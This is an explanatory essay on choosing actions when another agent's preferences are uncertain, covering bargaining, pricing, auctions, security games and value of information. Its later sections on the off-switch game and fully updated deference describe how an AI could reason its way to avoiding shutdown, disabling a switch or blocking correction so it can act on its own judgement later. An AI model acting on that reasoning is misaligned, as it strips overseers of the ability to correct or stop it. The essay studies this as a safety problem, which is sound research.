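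The loss from a very small spread is also the easiest to avoid. A decision maker who always adds a margin of 0.05 to the estimate offers 0.35 and earns 0.65 for every w up to 0.05, which is at most 0.05 less than the best possible. At w = 0.1 the same margin earns 0.49, while a margin of 0.1 would earn 0.60. For any spread, some single number would lead to the right offer if the decision maker treated it as the true t, since one who was sure that t was 0.40 would offer 0.40. But finding that number requires the distribution and the payoff, and it isn't an estimate of what the other agent wants.

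As the spread w grows, the best offer rises until w = 0.233 and then falls. It is 0.50 at both w = 0.2 and w = 0.3. When the posterior is narrow, the best offer satisfies even the most demanding type, and it rises with the spread because a wider posterior makes that type more demanding. Widening the posterior also lowers its density, so cutting the offer by a given amount drives away fewer types. Beyond w = 0.233, the decision maker does better with an offer that the most demanding types reject. Learning that the spread is larger than one thought is therefore not enough to determine whether to offer more or less.

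Noise in the other agent's choices makes the probability of acceptance rise gradually around the threshold t instead of jumping there. Suppose the agent accepts an offer of x with probability 1/(1 + exp(−b(x − t))), the noisy-choice formula, with b = 20. An offer 0.1 above t then succeeds 88% of the time, and one 0.1 below it succeeds 12% of the time. A decision maker who knows about the noise but treats t as certain to be 0.3 already adds a margin and offers 0.418. If t is in fact uniform with w = 0.1, the best offer is about 0.436, and the loss from collapsing the posterior to a point estimate is 0.002, about a hundredth of the loss without noise. The loss depends on how large the spread in t is compared with the range of offers over which the agent's reply would be uncertain even if t were known.

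### Naming a price

Pricing is the same problem with the roles relabelled. The share the decision maker keeps, 1 − x, is a price, and the other agent pays it if it doesn't exceed the value of the deal to them. For a single buyer whose value has distribution function F, Shah, in *Mechanism Design w/ Money*, a university lecture, gives the rule that the seller should post the price r that maximises

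r(1 − F(r)).

Suppose the item costs the seller nothing and the buyer's value is uniform between 1 − w and 1 + w. For w up to 1/3, the best price is 1 − w, at which the buyer always buys. For larger w, it is (1 + w)/2. As w grows, the best price falls from 1 to 2/3 and then rises back towards 1. The plug-in price of 1 sells half the time for any w above 0, so it earns 0.5 on average. Collapsing the posterior to a point estimate therefore loses the seller an average of 0.5 − w for w up to 1/3, at which point the loss is 0.17.

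Beyond that point, pricing at the mean loses (1 − w)²/(8w) in expected income. The loss is 0.03 at w = 0.6. It falls to zero at w = 1, where the seller knows only that the buyer's value is between 0 and 2, because the mean happens to be the best price for that uniform distribution. By contrast, a seller who knows the value to within 1% loses almost half of the best expected income by pricing at the mean.

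Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, solved the problem for a seller with one object and several possible buyers, who doesn't know how much any of them would pay. The seller designs the auction itself, anticipating an equilibrium among the bidders, to get the highest expected utility. The balance condition for a single buyer can be rewritten as

r − (1 − F(r))/f(r) = 0.

Economists call the expression on the left the bidder's virtual value. It is the bidder's value minus a correction for what the seller doesn't know. If values are independent and virtual values rise with actual ones, the seller's best auction gives the object to the bidder with the highest virtual value, unless no virtual value is positive, in which case the seller keeps it.

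For two buyers with values uniform between 0 and 2, the virtual value is 2v − 2, which is positive when v exceeds 1. The seller earns the most on average from an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid or a minimum price of 1, whichever is higher. This auction earns 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the same auction without a minimum and 0.75 for posting a price of 1. Calculating virtual values requires the distribution and its density at every possible value, so a seller who can't put probabilities on values needs another criterion, such as minimax regret.

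### Mean preference and mean behaviour

Suppose a buyer values a good at either 0 or 2, with equal probability. The posterior mean of her valuation is 1, so a plug-in seller charges 1. She buys only if her valuation is 2, so the seller earns 0.5 on average. If she buys when indifferent, a seller who charges 2 also makes a sale half the time and earns 1 on average. The plug-in seller therefore loses half the achievable income, even though the estimated mean is correct.

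The seller needs the buyer's average behaviour, which is to buy with probability ½ at any price above 0 and up to 2. A buyer with the mean valuation would instead always buy at prices up to 1 and never above. No single valuation makes a buyer who always acts in her own interest buy half the time at both 0.10 and 1.90. In the noisy-choice model, only b = 0 produces this behaviour, and a buyer with b = 0 ignores the price.

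Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, prove an exact result about mean behaviour in games such as poker. A player has a posterior over the opponent's possible strategies, each of which assigns a probability to every course of play. The expected payoff of any strategy against the whole posterior equals its payoff against a single strategy, the posterior mean. As in the linearity proof, this holds because the player's payoff is linear in the opponent's probabilities. The result covers games with any number of players and with hidden cards. Ganzfried and Sun suspected that others had known it, but they hadn't found it stated explicitly.

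Their own small poker game is an example. Each player has put $1 into the pot. The opponent gets a king or a jack with equal probability and bets $10 or $1. The decision maker, who always has a queen, then calls or folds. Suppose the opponent always bets $10 with a king and bets $10 with a jack with probability q. Calling the large bet is better than folding only if q is above 5/6. If q is equally likely to be 1 or 0.6, its mean is 0.8, so the decision maker should fold. The full calculation gives the same answer. Over all deals, calling every large bet loses $1.10 on average (nothing if q is 1 and $2.20 if q is 0.6), while folding to every large bet loses $0.90.

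The same step works for a seller or any other decision maker whose payoff depends on the reply. If P(r | a, t) is the probability that type t gives reply r to option a, then

W(a) = Σ_t p(t) Σ_r P(r | a, t) v(a, r) = Σ_r P̄(r | a) v(a, r),

where P̄(r | a) is the posterior mean probability of each reply. A decision maker can therefore discard the posterior and keep a single table of mean replies without losing anything, as long as v depends on the type only through the reply. The order of the steps matters. One works out the reply of each type first and averages afterwards. Averaging the utilities first and then working out one reply is a different calculation, and the step from utilities to replies is generally not linear, so the theorem gives it no support.

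Errors in predicting the other agent's behaviour also affect payoffs differently from errors in estimating its utilities. Ganzfried and Sun show that if no payoff exceeds M in absolute value and the opponent has N possible actions, then an error of less than ε/(MN) in the probability of each action changes the expected payoff by less than ε. No such bound holds for errors in utilities. In the ultimatum, an estimate of the least acceptable share that is 0.001 too low reduces the payoff from 0.70 to zero.

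A decision maker who records behaviour instead of modelling utilities needs an entry for every option, including those nobody has tried. A shop that has sold umbrellas at 5 and at 6 has evidence about how buyers behave at those prices, but none about 9. A model of preferences links behaviour across prices, since a buyer who values an umbrella at 7 would buy at 5 or 6 and refuse at 9.

A player also needs more than the mean strategy to learn. Suppose two players each expect an opponent to bluff half the time. The first player's belief is equivalent to having seen one bluff and one honest bet, and the second's to fifty of each. Both should make the same move now, but after one more bluff, the first player's mean rises to 0.67 and the second's to 0.505. Ganzfried and Sun's procedure therefore responds to the mean in each round but updates the full posterior. When the opponent's cards stay hidden,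 a player can't just count actions, because the same bet could have come from different hands. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) describes the posterior mean as much harder to compute in such games.

### What people offer

Decades of ultimatum game experiments with real money give some idea of how people choose when they don't know what the other side will accept. Most students propose an even split, and the mean offer is between 40% and 45% of the money. A proposer who assumed that responders cared only about money would offer the smallest possible amount. But students refuse offers of 20% about half the time, so such an offer earns the proposer about 40% of the money on average, less than the 50% from an even split that everyone accepts.

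*“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports results from the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Players in the 564 pairs were anonymous to each other and mostly divided cash worth at least a day's wages. Mean offers ranged from about a quarter of the total to more than half, and refusal rates also varied widely. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, turned down 24% of all offers and 43% of those at or below 20%. The Tsimane of Bolivia refused none of 70 offers, although almost half were 30% or less. An offer that would be sensible in one society would therefore be too risky or needlessly generous in another.

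For each society with enough data, Henrich and colleagues estimated the income-maximising offer, the x that maximises (1 − x)F(x) when F is based on the responders' actual decisions. The mean offer was above this figure in every such society, and in roughly half of them the gap was too large to be explained by sampling error. The Hadza and the farmers among the Sangu, another Tanzanian people, came close to maximising income. The researchers couldn't make the estimate for four societies in which no one refused an offer, or for the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, who refused offers above one half about as often as low ones. This pattern of refusals also contradicts the assumption that each responder accepts any share above some minimum.

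Dislike of risk could explain these offers only if proposers were implausibly cautious. A cautious proposer would choose an offer of 40% that always succeeds over an offer of 10% that succeeds two times in three, although both earn 60% of the pie on average. But even among the Shona of Zimbabwe, the mildest of these cases, a proposer would have to value a 50% chance of $9 the same as a guaranteed $0.04. When the researchers measured attitudes to risk directly among the Sangu and the Mapuche of Chile, people in both groups preferred risky gambles to safe ones, and these preferences did not predict their offers.

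Proposers may instead have been unsure how often people refuse offers. To see how pessimistic they would have to be, Henrich and colleagues resampled their data 1,000 times and calculated the income-maximising offer for each sample. In six societies, the mean offer was higher than all of these calculated offers.

| Society | Mean offer | Highest of 1,000 estimates of the income-maximising offer |
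|---|---|---|
| Achuar | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Shona | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Orma | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Sangu herders | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Machiguenga | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Mapuche | 0.335 | 0.33 |

The researchers concluded that proposers act as if they know the highest offer that anyone might refuse and go just above it. This fits four of the societies better than it fits the Achuar and the Sangu herders, whose offers were well above that level. Offering just above it resembles the best policy for a narrow uniform posterior, which is to satisfy the most demanding type. But a proposer who is uncertain about refusal rates and wants the highest average income would average the possible rates into one acceptance curve and choose the best offer for that curve. If the resampled estimates represent what proposers believed, averaging would lead to a lower offer than planning for the worst case. Proposers who wanted only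 income must have been more pessimistic about refusals than the data justify, or disliked unknown odds for their own sake.

Proposers may also have wanted more than income. Among the Orma, the Hadza and the Tsimane, other players played a version of the game in which the receiver can't refuse. They still gave away 31%, 20% and 32% on average, which is 60% to 86% of what proposers in the same societies offered when refusal was possible. Much of the typical offer therefore seems unrelated to the risk of refusal. The estimates for some societies are also fragile. The Machiguenga of Peru refused one offer out of 21, so their whole acceptance curve depends on one person's decision. The experiments show that people leave a margin above the income-maximising offer, but they are weak evidence about how people use their uncertainty.

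### Committing first against an unknown opponent

In some conflicts, the decision maker chooses a policy and the other agent studies it before responding. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, where the decision maker is the leader and the other agent is the follower. The leader can commit to a policy that randomizes. For example, if a guard picks at random which building to check each night, a patient burglar can learn the odds for each building but not which one the guard will check tonight.

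*Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) uses a small game to illustrate the advantage of going first. In each cell, the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose at once, the leader does better by playing *a* whatever the follower does, so the follower plays *c* and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to *b*, the follower does better by playing *d*, and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to playing *a* and *b* with equal probability, the follower still plays *d*, and the leader gets 3.5.

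The leader can do better still by playing a more often. If the leader plays a with probability p, the follower expects a payoff of p from c and 2(1 − p) from d, and so plays d as long as p is no more than 2/3. At p = 2/3 the follower is indifferent, and the leader earns 3.67 on average if the follower still plays d. As in the ultimatum, the plug-in choice leaves the other agent barely willing to cooperate.

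Suppose now that the follower's payoff of 2 in the bottom right cell is uncertain, and is equally likely to be 2 or 1. A follower with a payoff of 1 plays d only if p is no more than ½. The leader has three natural commitments:

| Belief used to choose p | p | Payoff if the follower's value is 2 | Payoff if it is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that it is 2 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 1.67 | 2.67 |
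| Certain that it is the mean, 1.5 | 0.60 | 3.60 | 1.60 | 2.60 |
| Both values, equally likely | 0.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |

Using the mean loses 0.90, more than assuming that the value is 2, because it lowers the payoff against one follower without getting the other to respond favorably. The safer commitment loses only 0.17 when the value is 2 and gains 1.83 when it is 1, so it is the better choice unless the probability that the value is 1 is below 1/12.

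Paruchuri and colleagues treat uncertainty about the attacker in the same way, on a larger scale. The leader has a prior probability for each type of follower, and each type has its own table of payoffs. Their algorithm, DOBSS, searches for the commitment that gives the leader the highest average payoff when every type makes its own best reply. It works out each type's reply from that type's own payoffs, and averages only the leader's resulting payoffs.

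An older method applies Harsanyi's idea directly and turns the problem into one game with a single combined follower, whose payoffs are averages over the types. Unlike replacing the posterior with its mean, this averaging loses no information, because each of the combined follower's actions is a complete plan with a separate reply for every type. But the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of types. With four possible replies and 14 types, there are 4¹⁴, or about 268 million. DOBSS avoids building a table of all these plans, but the underlying problem is still NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

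In the test case, a security robot patrols some of the houses in a neighbourhood, and a robber learns the patrol odds and then picks one house. The robber always succeeds at a house off the route, and on the route is more likely to be caught at a house the robot visits early. The types of robber differ in how much they value the goods in each house and how much they mind getting caught. With four houses, DOBSS handled 14 types of robber in under 400 seconds on a desktop computer, while the two earlier methods that need the combined table handled no more than five types in half an hour. The test compared ways of solving the same problem, so it doesn't show how much a patrol planned against one average robber would have lost. At the time of publication, Los Angeles International Airport was testing ARMOR, a scheduling system built around DOBSS.

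## When the decision can wait: asking, observing and deferring

Suppose a host can serve a guest either a particular dish or a plain one with utility 0. One guest's utility for the particular dish is certainly 0.2, while another's is equally likely to be +1 or −0.6. A host who must choose at once has no reason to distinguish between them, because the expected utility is 0.2 for both. If the host can ask first, the second guest accepts the dish half the time, for a utility of +1, and otherwise eats the plain one, for an average of 0.5. The chance to ask therefore adds 0.3 to expected utility with the wide posterior and nothing with the narrow one, even though the payoff is still linear in utility.

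The general form of this gain is the value of perfect information:

E[max_a V(a, t)] − max_a E[V(a, t)].

In the left term, the decision maker learns the other agent's type t before picking the best option for it, while in the right term they pick one option for all types. The difference is never negative, because a decision maker who learns t can still pick the option they would have chosen without knowing it. The difference is zero when one option is best for every possible type. For example, the host has a wide posterior if the guest's utility for the dish could be anything from 1 to 9, but would serve it whatever the guest's answer.

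If a single type t̂ replaces the posterior, whether it is the mean or the mode, both terms become max_a V(a, t̂) and the gain is always zero. If asking a question reduces utility by 0.1, a host who plans with the mean utility of 0.2 never asks, and so gives up an average of 0.2. The linearity proof still holds because it doesn't cover asking, which yields max(u, 0) − 0.1 when the guest's utility is u, and that is not linear in u.

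### Letting an informed agent decide

Suppose an act is worth U to the other agent and not acting is worth 0. The decision maker's posterior for U is normal with mean m and spread s. The decision maker can act, refrain, or leave the decision to the other agent, who knows U and allows the act only if U is positive.

Write U = m + sz, where z has a standard normal distribution with density f and distribution function F. The other agent allows the act when z is above −m/s, so the expected payoff from deferring is

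∫ (m + sz) f(z) dz, from −m/s to infinity, = m F(m/s) + s f(m/s).

The last term uses the fact that the integral of z f(z) from any point c upwards is f(c). A decision maker who doesn't defer gets m or 0, whichever is larger. Subtracting that gives, for either sign of m,

gain from deferring = s f(m/s) − |m| F(−|m|/s).

For m = 1, a decision maker who can't defer should act, and expects a payoff of 1. Deferring adds the following:

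| Spread s | Chance that the act is unwelcome | Gain from deferring | Gain if asking costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | −0.096 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | −0.017 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 0.296 |
| 4 | 40% | 1.145 | 1.045 |

With a cost of 0.1, asking is worthwhile only when the spread is above about 1.07. Below that, the decision maker should act without asking, as someone using the mean would. The gain from asking falls quickly as the spread shrinks, to about two millionths at s = 0.25. For large spreads, it grows almost in proportion to s. The gain is also larger when the decision was closer before asking. At s = 1, it is 0.40 for m = 0, 0.083 for m = 1 and 0.008 for m = 2.

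Often the decision maker can't get a definite answer but can observe something related to U. Suppose they see one reading of U with a normal error of standard deviation h, then act if their updated mean is positive. Before they see the reading, that updated mean has a standard deviation of s²/√(s² + h²). Substituting this for s in the formula gives the reading's value. With m = 1 and s = h = 2, the standard deviation is 1.41 and the reading is worth 0.20, about half as much as a definite answer. The value of waiting therefore depends on how far new evidence could move the mean, and uncertainty that no evidence can reduce adds nothing to it.

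### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is designed to maximise the person's utility but is uncertain how much an act is worth to her. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce its plan and wait for her to either switch it off or let it proceed.

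Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can usually replace a distribution over reward functions with its mean. But they argue that this assumes the agent can't learn any more about its reward, and a human reaching for an off switch is evidence about that reward. If the human never errs, waiting for her decision is at least as good for the robot as acting or switching itself off, whatever it believes. Waiting is better than acting by the average harm she prevents, and better than switching off by the average benefit she allows. The robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of these two amounts, which is positive whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. For a normal posterior, the deferral formula gives this incentive.

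The argument depends on a link between the human's decision and the value of the act. If a coin toss decided whether the robot got switched off, a robot with m = 1 would expect 0.5 from waiting and 1 from going ahead. Real people fall somewhere between this and perfect judgement. Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an act worth U, and π′(U) its rate of change. A standard identity for the normal distribution gives

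E[U π(U)] = m E[π(U)] + s² E[π′(U)],

and subtracting the larger of m and 0 leaves

gain from waiting = s² E[π′(U)] − |m| P(C),

where C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it just as often but at random. The first is larger when the robot is less certain and when her decisions respond more sharply to the value of the act.

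The next table again uses m = 1 and compares a human who always judges U correctly with one who misjudges it by a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1.

| Spread s | Gain from waiting, human never errs | Gain from waiting, human errs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.159 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.126 |
| 1 | 0.083 | −0.020 |
| 2 | 0.396 | 0.318 |
| 4 | 1.145 | 1.099 |

A robot that is certain the act is worth 1 expects a fallible human to block the act 16% of the time, so it concludes that waiting can only lose value. Sometimes it is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

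Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that serves customers with varying tastes and gets a noisy signal of what each one wants. The robot produced the most value when the spread of its beliefs matched that of the correct posterior. Making it less certain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to defer but eventually lowered the value it produced, because a robot that ignores its evidence is bad at picking which act to propose. The loss was steeper when the robot had more acts to choose from.

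### Learning from a message before deferring

The original off-switch game doesn't explain where the robot's beliefs come from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast it using Harsanyi's lottery, so that the value of the act is random and only the human sees it. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon object that this version still leaves out learning, and that it models an irrational human as someone who tries to minimise her own utility. They turn the problem into a signalling game, in which an informed player sends a message and an uninformed one responds.

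Here the message is a set of the human's choices between pairs of acts. The robot uses it to form a posterior over her utility function, and then considers replacing the status quo with a new act. It can carry out the new act, do nothing, or defer to her. Her choices contain some random error. Benavoli and colleagues prove a result for each combination of a certain or uncertain robot and an infallible or fallible human:

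| | Human never errs | Human sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is certain of her utilities | Deferring ties with the better of the other two options | Deferring is never optimal |
| Robot is uncertain | Deferring is always optimal | Deferring is optimal if its expected payoff is at least that of both other options |

When the status quo is worth exactly 0, their condition for an uncertain robot and a fallible human gives the same figures as the last column of the previous table. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for a robot to defer to a fallible human, but it isn't sufficient.

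Benavoli and colleagues then add a penalty for each message the human sends to the robot. Deferring requires one extra message, her reply. A certain robot now never defers, even to a human who never errs, because deferring would at best match its own choice before the penalty is subtracted. An uncertain robot defers only when the gain is large enough to offset the penalty, as in the example where asking lowers the payoff by 0.1. They conclude that a human who values her supervisory role should not penalize her own messages to the robot. But if replying burdens her, leaving that burden out of the robot's payoff makes it ask questions that aren't worth her time.

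Benavoli and colleagues also ask whether the human might do better by misreporting her preferences. In this game the robot wants to maximise her utility, so reporting truthfully is always her best strategy when her choices contain no random error. But a human who knows in advance that she will misjudge one particular comparison might gain by misleading the robot about it, although they expect that this would not benefit her over repeated interactions.

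One test of the results used 1,000 simulations. Each drew a random utility function and generated 30 noisy choices from it. The robot then inferred the utilities in four ways. One used only the posterior mode, which is roughly what a neural network trained with a complexity penalty produces. The other three approximated the full posterior with increasing accuracy. The robot never deferred when it used the mode, but it sometimes did with the other three methods, and its decisions differed little among those three.

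The zero is not surprising, since the theorem already implies that a robot with no uncertainty won't defer to a fallible human. The comparison with the Laplace approximation, the simplest of the three, is more informative. This approximation centres a normal distribution on the mode, so a robot using it started from the same best guess as the robot that never deferred. The spread alone therefore accounts for the difference in behaviour. The reported results give only the share of each decision, so they don't show how much payoff the robot lost by never deferring.

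*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an earlier version of this work, concludes that designers should not build AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty. This conclusion follows if the robot always picks the option with the highest expected payoff. But a designer could also program a point-estimate robot to ask before every important act. The robot would then defer, but it could not tell which questions were worth asking.

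### Choosing which questions to ask

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) uses the value of information to choose which questions to ask a woman before advising her on prenatal testing. Two tests can detect conditions such as Down's syndrome, but both raise the risk of miscarriage, and the riskier one is more accurate and available earlier. The best choice depends heavily on how the woman feels about each outcome. The model has 108 outcomes, too many to ask about one by one.

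The method starts with a prior over utility functions, estimated from other patients. It finds the best strategy for the mean utility function, since the current choice depends only on the mean. It then estimates how much the patient can expect to lose because that strategy might not suit her. If the expected loss is above a set threshold, she answers another question by choosing between a certain outcome and a lottery, like the one offered to the travel agent's client. Her answer sets an upper or lower limit on one utility. The method selects the outcome and odds with the highest value of information, updates the posterior with her answer, and repeats. Like Ganzfried and Sun's poker player, it acts on the mean but needs the full posterior to learn.

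Chajewska and colleagues had utility functions from 51 pregnant women. They estimated the prior from four-fifths of these functions and tested the method on the rest, once for each possible age of the mother. They compared a looser and a stricter threshold, with utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranges cover the different ages.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
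| Most questions asked | 16 | 16 |
| Average utility lost | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest utility lost | 0.28 | 0.087 |

A handful of questions was usually enough for a good decision, but the looser threshold left at least one woman with a strategy that was worse than her best option by more than a quarter of the utility scale. The method usually overestimated the remaining loss, so it tended to ask too many questions rather than too few. Its questions were also easier than those in conventional interviews, which narrow in on the odds at which a patient is indifferent, where people make the most mistakes. The method's questions mostly stayed well away from that point. However, the data set was small, and the answers came from stored utility functions, so the test didn't account for patients getting tired or contradicting themselves.

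The method calculates the value of each question as if it were the last, so it can undervalue a series of questions. The travel agent from the holiday example begins with even odds on whether the client loves the coast or the mountains. One noisy choice raises the probability of one or the other to 0.73. The lake is still the best booking, so one observation alone is worth nothing. There is a 61% chance that a second choice agrees with the first. If it does, the agent books the client's apparent favourite for an expected utility of 0.88, and otherwise books the lake for 0.80. The average is 0.85, so the two observations together are worth 0.05. An agent who only makes observations with immediate value would never make the first one.

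*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* treats the whole interview as one planning problem, where the goal is to balance the effort of asking questions against the quality of the final decision. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a sequential decision problem with a hidden state, here the user's utility function.) It points out that finding the best decision rarely requires complete knowledge of the user's preferences. A travel agent, for example, doesn't need to know how a client feels about a resort that is fully booked.

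### Learning while acting

A decision maker can sometimes start work before it has finished learning. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to build a helpful agent. A reward learner works out what the person wants and then acts on the result, while an assistant plans its learning and acting together.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* gives the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for someone who is busy elsewhere, without knowing which filling she wants. The robot makes the dough, which every pie needs, and leaves the filling until it can find out more. Suppose there are three equally likely fillings, the right one gives a reward of 1, the wrong ones give 0, and waiting for her reduces the reward by 0.1. A robot that plans with the mean reward function values every filling at 1/3 and bakes any one of them straight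 away. A robot that makes the dough and waits gets 0.9.

To behave this way, a robot needs both a full posterior and a plan for what it will do after each possible answer. If it planned as though no more evidence would arrive, it could know that all three fillings are equally likely and still bake at once. Planning for each answer makes assistance harder to compute than acting on a fixed estimate.

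*AssistanceZero* (2025) similarly criticizes autocomplete coding tools for predicting the user's actions instead of complementing them. It describes an assistance game as one where the assistant and user share a reward function that only the user knows at the start. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies a repeated version in which the human sees relevant information each round and the assistant sees only the human's actions. It measures how far the pair falls short of the best joint policies in hindsight, and gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this setting.

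If evidence could arrive at any time, a decision maker has to balance earning a good average reward now against keeping options open for later. Alexander Turner proved a theorem about this trade-off, and a simple version takes one line to derive. Suppose that after each step there is a probability p that the decision maker learns the true reward function and can act on it from then on. Let R̄(x) be the posterior mean reward in state x, and let Q(x) be the value of the best policy from x once the reward function is known, averaged over the candidates. If W(x) is the value of the best policy before learning, and x′ is the next state, then

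W(x) = R̄(x) + γ max_a E[(1 − p) W(x′) + p Q(x′)],

where γ is the discount factor. With p = 0 the decision maker should simply maximise the mean reward, as in Ramachandran and Amir's theorem. With a positive p, states from which many different goals are achievable earn a bonus through Q.

Consider an agent who has to house a client who is out of reach. The client loves one of two districts, worth 1 a month, and hates the other, worth 0, and the agent has no idea which is which. A permanent lease elsewhere is worth 0.6 a month to her, and a temporary flat is worth 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the lease has a total value of 6 and the temporary flat, if she never calls, has a value of 5. If she does call, the agent can move her to the right district the following month, so from then on she gets 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. The temporary flat is therefore worth

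(0.5 + 8.55p)/(0.1 + 0.9p),

which exceeds 6 once p is above about 3%. At a 10% chance of a call each month it is worth 7.1. An agent who collapses the posterior to its mean would sign the lease.

### Fully updated deference

The value of keeping options open can also give a robot a reason to resist being switched off, because it has no options once it is off. This is part of the problem of fully updated deference, an objection to proposals to make an AI accept shutdown by making it uncertain about its own goals. The objection is set out in the essay *updated deference*.

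Under the proposal, the AI has several candidates for the correct utility function, and believes that people know which is right and act on it reasonably well. When they move to shut it down, it infers that it was pursuing the wrong candidate and that they will do better without it. This works only if the candidates differ enough that no compromise satisfies them all. If the only candidates were filling the universe with paperclips and filling it with staples, filling half with each would probably score higher on average than anything people could manage.

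The objection is that the AI could instead stay on, watch what people do until it has learned all it can, and then pursue the right candidate itself. In the table with a fallible human, a robot with m = 1 and s = 2 expects 1.318 from waiting for her decision. It would expect 1.396 if it could disable the switch, learn U from other evidence, and then act only if U is positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their model, where the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information.

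Even after the AI has gathered all the evidence it can, it may still be uncertain about people's preferences. The AI can only average over this remaining uncertainty, so it behaves like an agent with one fixed utility function, the posterior mean. The gain from deferring is then zero at best. An AI that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown now, so that it can act on its better-informed judgement later. It has the same reason to stop people from changing how it interprets the evidence.

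People want an off switch mainly in case the AI's prior is wrong. An AI whose candidate utility functions all leave out something important would become confident in the wrong goal and treat attempts to correct it as mistakes. The essay accepts that people would have nothing to fear from an AI's refusal to defer if it had correctly learned what they want, just as a good carer doesn't obey every angry demand from a toddler. If a designer could specify a prior that reliably leads to the right utility function, the designer could let the AI learn as fast as possible.

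Designers probably can't keep the AI deferential by preventing it from ever completing its learning. The essay considers making human behaviour uninformative about the correct utility function. But the AI defers only because it expects people to act well on that function, and if they do, their behaviour reveals it. If people instead acted in a way that suited all the remaining candidate functions, the AI could probably find an action that suited those functions even better. Uncertainty unrelated to any observation also fails, because the AI then has no reason to think people know better.

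Learning may never be complete, because preferences change and people's past behaviour may not show what they want in new situations. If the value of an act shifts between decisions enough to restore a spread of 1, consulting the human is worth 0.083 at m = 1, however often the robot has consulted her before. This argument works well for an assistant that can't easily learn except by asking. It is weaker for the essay's target, a highly capable AI with many other sources of evidence, because a reason to consult people doesn't by itself give the AI a reason to let them switch it off.

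The essay itself suggests looking for an AI that believes its reasoning about its goals will come out wrong even after accounting for that belief. It compares this to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which a reliable predictor tells someone that Death will be waiting in whichever of two cities they choose. The essay offers this only as a direction for research, because an agent normally expects evidence to improve its conclusions.

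Benavoli and colleagues propose a solution to the shutdown problem that doesn't depend on the AI remaining uncertain. They give the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so the AI compares options first by whether they comply with it and considers the rest of the human's utility only to break ties. No amount of success at the task can then justify evading shutdown. Lexical priority abandons the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition that no outcome may be infinitely better or worse than another. If the priority extends to gambles, it also makes the AI extremely cautious, because the AI would give up any benefit to avoid the smallest increase in the probability of disobeying the instruction.

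## The case for penalising uncertainty

A host who maximises expected utility and can't ask questions is indifferent between a dish worth exactly 0.2 to the guest and one equally likely to be worth +1 or −0.6. Some decision makers would rather serve the first dish, because they think the less certain of two options with the same expected utility should rank lower. For them, the spread of the posterior matters even when the payoff is linear in utility and no more evidence can arrive.

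### Two ways to penalise spread

The simplest such rule scores each option by its mean utility minus k standard deviations, where k sets the strength of the penalty. The uncertain dish has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. With k = 0.5 it scores 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the host serves the plain dish, worth 0. If k is below 0.25, the host serves the uncertain dish.

If the alternative is worth 0, the rule is to act only when the mean m exceeds k times the spread s. With m = 1 and k = 2, the decision maker stops acting once s passes 0.5. At that point, a normal posterior still gives a 98% chance that the other agent would welcome the act, and refraining gives up an expected payoff of 1.

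The standard deviation also penalises good surprises. A dish worth 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. With k = 1 it scores −2, so the host chooses the plain dish instead, even though the guest could only gain from the riskier one.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average payoff over the worst cases that make up a chosen share of the probability, such as 10%. Suppose a dish is worth +2 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05. Its mean is 1.4, but half of the worst 10% of cases give −10 and the other half +2, so its CVaR is −4. An older measure, value at risk, is the payoff at the edge of the worst 10%. That is +2 here, and it would still be +2 if the bad outcome were −1,000. CVaR also avoids the mistake with the dish that could only please, because that dish has a CVaR of 0, the same as the plain one.

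For a normal posterior, the two penalties are equivalent, because choosing a tail share is the same as choosing k. The average of the worst 10% of cases is m − 1.75s, and the average of the worst 5% is m − 2.06s.

### Keeping away from the unfamiliar

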